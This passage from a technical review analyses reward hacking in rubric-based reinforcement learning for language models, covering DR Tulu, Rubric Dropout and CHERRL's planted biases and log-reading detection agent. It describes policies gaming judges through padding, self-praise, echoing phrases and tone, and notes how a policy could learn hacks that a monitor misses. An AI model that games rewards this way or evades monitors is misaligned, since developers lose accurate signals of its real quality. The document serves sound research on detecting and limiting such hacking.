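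A checklist that changes during training may also have to catch the same hack twice. Once no report has the fault, the standard deviation of the scores on that criterion is zero again, and the criterion is dropped. The same question doesn't return for about 280 steps, and the policy could relearn the hack by then. Something similar happened with the citation reward. The team switched it off because it no longer improved results and was slowing training, then brought it back when the citations got worse.

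Ranking criteria by standard deviation also favours noisy criteria. A vague criterion that the judge marks almost at random can have a standard deviation near 0.5 and displace a clear criterion that catches a rare fault.

For coverage hacking, the positive criteria are probably the bigger risk. With a fixed checklist, an extra paragraph earns a point only if it matches an item. In DR Tulu's training, GPT-4.1 reads the extra paragraph and may write a criterion that rewards it, since it has to credit new and relevant knowledge. One example in its prompt rewards a response for addressing edge cases. A policy that added a few unusual facts to every report could lead GPT-4.1 to add criteria that reward them. GPT-4.1 is also told to write few criteria, and only ones that separate good reports from bad. This may limit the problem, but the paper doesn't test whether it does.

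### What DR Tulu gained

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on the four report benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, just above the 64.9 of OpenAI's research agent. Two of the benchmarks also score separate qualities:

| Benchmark and quality | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScholarQA: checklist coverage | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| ScholarQA: relevance of the answer | 91.0 | 98.8 |
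| ScholarQA: citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| ScholarQA: citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench: comprehensiveness | 36.3 | 44.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench: depth | 35.3 | 44.5 |
| DeepResearch Bench: following instructions | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| DeepResearch Bench: readability | 39.5 | 42.4 |

Coverage and relevance rose together, which is some evidence against crude padding, though a relevance score would probably not detect padding that stays on topic. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, by contrast, relevance fell as coverage rose.

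Short factual questions are a more independent test, because they have answer keys and were never used in the reward. At an early checkpoint, the policy's average accuracy on three sets of these questions had risen from 58.0% to 61.3%, with most of the gain on one set that requires browsing websites. So the policy had become better at finding information, not only at pleasing a judge. We can infer little from this about whether its reports also contained more padding.

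Changes in the reports' length are harder to track because Shao and colleagues plot the policy's total output, including the text that its tools returned. The total fell at first, rose slowly and then declined again after thousands of steps. The reports themselves could have grown while the tool output shrank. On ScholarQA, the trained model's reports were less than a third as long as those of OpenAI's agent, but the paper gives no comparable figure for the model before reinforcement learning.

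Several comparisons help to show where the gains came from:

- **Without the changing criteria.** Training on the permanent criteria alone lowered the average on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Fixed criteria from a search therefore probably account for most of the improvement.
- **Without the citation reward.** Two runs continued from the same checkpoint at step 650. By step 1,300, the one without the citation reward averaged 61.2 and the one with it 60.6.
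- **With a weaker judge.** Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, replaced the GPT models as both judge and writer of criteria. After 1,000 steps, the policy averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 under the GPT models. In this run, the writer saw only the final reports, because the search results didn't fit in its context.

The loss with the weaker judge was small compared with the damage that weak judges did in other studies. But it was measured by benchmark scores after a quarter of the full training run, and hacking tends to appear late, so a full run could show more damage.

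The paper measures benchmark scores, not hacking, but it does report one warning sign. A policy that skipped the initial imitation stage earned the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned what GPT-4.1-mini specifically rewards. They also mention differences between the training and test criteria, and leave the question to later work. To test their suggestion, they could use a stronger judge to mark the training reports on the same criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and compare reports from before and after training without using a checklist.

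Changing the criteria during training takes many model calls. Each step uses 32 calls to GPT-4.1 to write new criteria. The judge then marks 256 reports on up to ten changing criteria (five kept and five new), one criterion per call, for up to 2,560 calls. Over 4,000 steps, that comes to 128,000 writing calls and as many as 10 million judge calls. With five permanent criteria per question, the minimum the prompt asks for, marking those takes 1,280 judge calls per step, so the changing criteria can triple the number to 3,840. The full run took 70 days, and more computing power didn't speed it up because of limits on how fast the team could call outside services.

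### Cheaper ways to add criteria

A developer who knows which tricks to expect can write criteria against them once. Yang and colleagues cite RIFL, a training method from the *AdvancedIF* project, which extends the checklist with a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures.

Even a single fixed criterion can help, as those for addressing the request directly and staying in scope did in the studies described earlier. Each added criterion requires one more mark per report. In DR Tulu's training, that means 256 more judge calls per step, or none if the judge marks the whole checklist at once.

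But a hand-written criterion is as fixed as the rest of the checklist. If it forbids a closing line that praises the answer, the policy can move the praise to the introduction or learn a trick that nobody listed. Someone then has to notice the new trick and write another criterion.

A language model can also write new criteria during training without searching, by comparing pairs or groups of responses. This takes less compute than DR Tulu's method because the model writing the criteria has much less to read. Shao and colleagues argue that such criteria can only reshape what the trained model already knows, since they bring in no outside facts. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't test changing criteria without search. In their test of fixed criteria, 500 steps of training raised the average score from 54.7 to 56.7 when the criteria were written after a search, and to 55.6 when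 they were written from memory.

The lack of search is a particular drawback in dealing with coverage hacking, because a writer that compares two responses can see that one contains an extra fact but, without sources, may not be able to tell whether it is true. The writer could then reward a made-up fact that is stated confidently.

### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues propose, leaves out a new random share of a question's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and computes the score from the rest. The same criteria apply to every answer in a group, because GRPO would otherwise compare scores from different checklists. Tests always use the full checklist.

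Suppose the software drops each criterion with probability f. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this multiplies every answer's average advantage by the same factor, 1 − f. Dropout therefore doesn't change which answers do best on average. It does add noise to the advantage:

variance = f × (1 − f) × sum of [weight × (mark − group's mean mark)]²

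For a lead of a given size, the noise is greatest when the lead comes from one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise makes the model slower to learn tricks that work on a single criterion, but they offer the idea only as intuition.

Dividing by the standard deviation may matter more. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight are tied, and the eighth leads because of a trick that meets one criterion. Its advantage is about 2.6 when the software keeps that criterion and zero when it doesn't, since all eight answers then tie. With half the criteria dropped, the average is 1.3. If the eighth answer leads on six criteria instead, the software drops all six together only about once in 64 steps, so the answer's average advantage stays close to 2.6. In this simple case, dropout halves the incentive to use the trick but hardly affects the incentive to write a broadly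 better answer.

A policy could adapt to dropout by finding a trick that works on many criteria at once. A template that meets six formatting criteria keeps nearly all its advantage, just as six real improvements would. Padding does too if the added facts match items across the checklist. Dropout should therefore work better against narrow tricks than against padding.

A variant called block dropout addresses part of this problem. If three criteria require the same thing in different words, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears half the time. One medical checklist in the training data, about an elbow injury in young children, has 16 criteria that fall into five groups. One group contains four criteria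 on why the injury becomes rarer with age, including one that requires only the exact phrase "ligament laxity". That criterion encourages echoing, and when the software drops it alone, the other three still reward a sentence on the same subject.

### What dropout gained

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, without search. They then tested the medical policies on HealthBench's hard subset and the science policies on 368 ResearchQA questions that were not in the training data. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600:

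| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

No run with dropout did worse than the run without it, and the training judge's scores on the training questions stayed about the same. In the 8B science runs, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37% to about 30%. The largest gains were on criteria that require analysis. At step 600, the 8B science policy met 56% of the criteria that require a comparison, compared with 42% without dropout, but its score on criteria that require an example was only four points higher.

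The medical gains are less certain. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. The 4B medical run that dropped half the criteria scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 when they repeated it, while the run without dropout scored 23.2. Every medical gain in the table is close to this 3.1-point difference between repeats, or smaller. Block dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons, but the largest of these gains also comes from the 4B medical runs, where independent dropout was ahead by about a point in the first pair of runs. The 8B model's gains of six to seven points in science are harder to attribute to chance.

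Even in science, dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The 8B runs peaked near step 200 with scores between 67.5 and 69.8. By step 600, scores had fallen by 21.5 points in the run without dropout and by 16.4 points in the run that dropped half the criteria. Dropout therefore mainly reduces how much the score falls if training continues past the peak. Stopping any of these runs at its peak would have helped more, though finding the peak requires a second judge or a signal such as the log-probability gap. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost 20 times as much per input token as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues could afford it for occasional tests but not for every answer.

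Both judges marked the answers against the benchmark's checklist, so the results are about judge errors and don't show whether dropout makes up for what a checklist leaves out. That seems unlikely, since any random part of the checklist leaves out the same things.

Dropout needs no extra judge calls. In this study, the judge marked all the criteria in one call, and the software ignored some of the marks. In a system like DR Tulu, where each mark takes a separate call, dropping half the criteria could halve the number of calls. But dropout is harder to use with short checklists. Even with the medical checklists, which averaged about 30 criteria, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Zhu and colleagues' research checklists have about seven criteria, so dropping half would leave only three or four to represent the whole question.

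Yang and colleagues also compared dropout with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. On the 8B medical task, POW3R scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the run with neither method. The stronger judge also rejected more of the credit given to POW3R's answers. Yang and colleagues suspect that the criteria on which answers differ are often the ones the policy is learning to game.

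That would also be a concern for DR Tulu, which keeps criteria by much the same rule, but DR Tulu also writes new criteria, some of which target the hacks. The evidence against POW3R is also weak, because it comes from a single run of a simplified version and a gap of 1.2 points.

### Dating the start of hacking

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to say whether a detector found it early or late. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by planting a known bias in the reward. Its training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges:

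reward = ordinary checklist score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. Because the software records both parts of the reward separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus while doing worse on the task.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. The biases rewarded particular words, a warm tone (blessing phrases), praise for the response itself, and a fixed structure. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which a gap between the reward and the ordinary score appeared together with frequent use of the rewarded feature in high-reward responses. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common step, and reported the full range.

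| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (range) | Detection agent's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, structure | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
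| VerInstruct, tone | – | none | – |
| HealthBench, structure | – | none | – |

The policy exploited six of the eight biases. The researchers think the other two features were too rare in their settings for the policy to come across, and that it might have found them with longer training.

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. Features with higher ratios generally became hacks sooner, presumably because ordinary training made them more common first. The evidence comes from only six runs, but if the pattern holds, a policy should discover coverage hacking early, because adding relevant material often does accompany a better answer. The ProRubric study fits this, since most of its loss in appropriateness had happened by step 50.

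Some policies that hacked still scored higher on HealthBench than the original model. The original model scored 42.8, and ordinary training raised this to 47.4. The score was 44.4 with the bias towards particular words and 43.2 with the tone bias, so those policies lost most of the benefit of training. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

### An agent that reads the training log

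The same researchers built a detection agent, a language model that searches the log of a training run for signs of hacking. It has access to the prompts, responses, checklists and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses to identify a possible change, counts how often the suspected feature occurs at different steps, and then narrows down when the change happened.

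Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent dated the start of hacking within the reference range in four of the six runs, and five or six steps too early in the other two. Its largest error was in the run that rewarded structure, where hacking came on gradually and the reference range spans 142 steps. A simpler monitor using the same model read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps and raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Showing the monitor the scores didn't help. General coding agents found hacking in every run but dated it less accurately.

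The agent was better at identifying when a hack began than at describing it. It located the start of the HealthBench tone hack to within seven steps, but described the hack as padding with comments about the response. A developer who wrote a negative criterion from that description would penalize the wrong behavior.

Detection needs no judge calls during training. The agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost around five cents, compared with roughly $1.50 for the coding agent that used Claude Opus. A developer could afford to run the cheaper agent many times during training.

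But the test doesn't show that the agent would catch hacking during training. The agent read logs of finished runs, so it could compare early responses with late ones in which the hack was obvious. Partway through training, it would have only the first faint signs. Hacking had also occurred in all six test runs, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Including the two runs in which the policy ignored the bias would have been a natural first step toward measuring that.

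Training doesn't reward a policy for evading the agent as long as the agent's verdict stays out of the reward. If a developer turned the verdict into a penalty, the policy could learn forms of the hack that the agent misses. Using the verdict only to decide when to stop training or which criterion to add is safer, although a developer who keeps restarting training until the agent no longer detects hacking also selects for hacks that it misses.

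Coverage hacking would be a harder test than any of the planted biases. A program can count repeated words and self-praise, but a padded report contains different facts each time and can look like an improvement. CHERRL could create such a test if its second judge gave the bonus for naming extra topics without analysing them. Researchers would then know when the hacking started and could check whether the agent notices it before the reports have become much longer.
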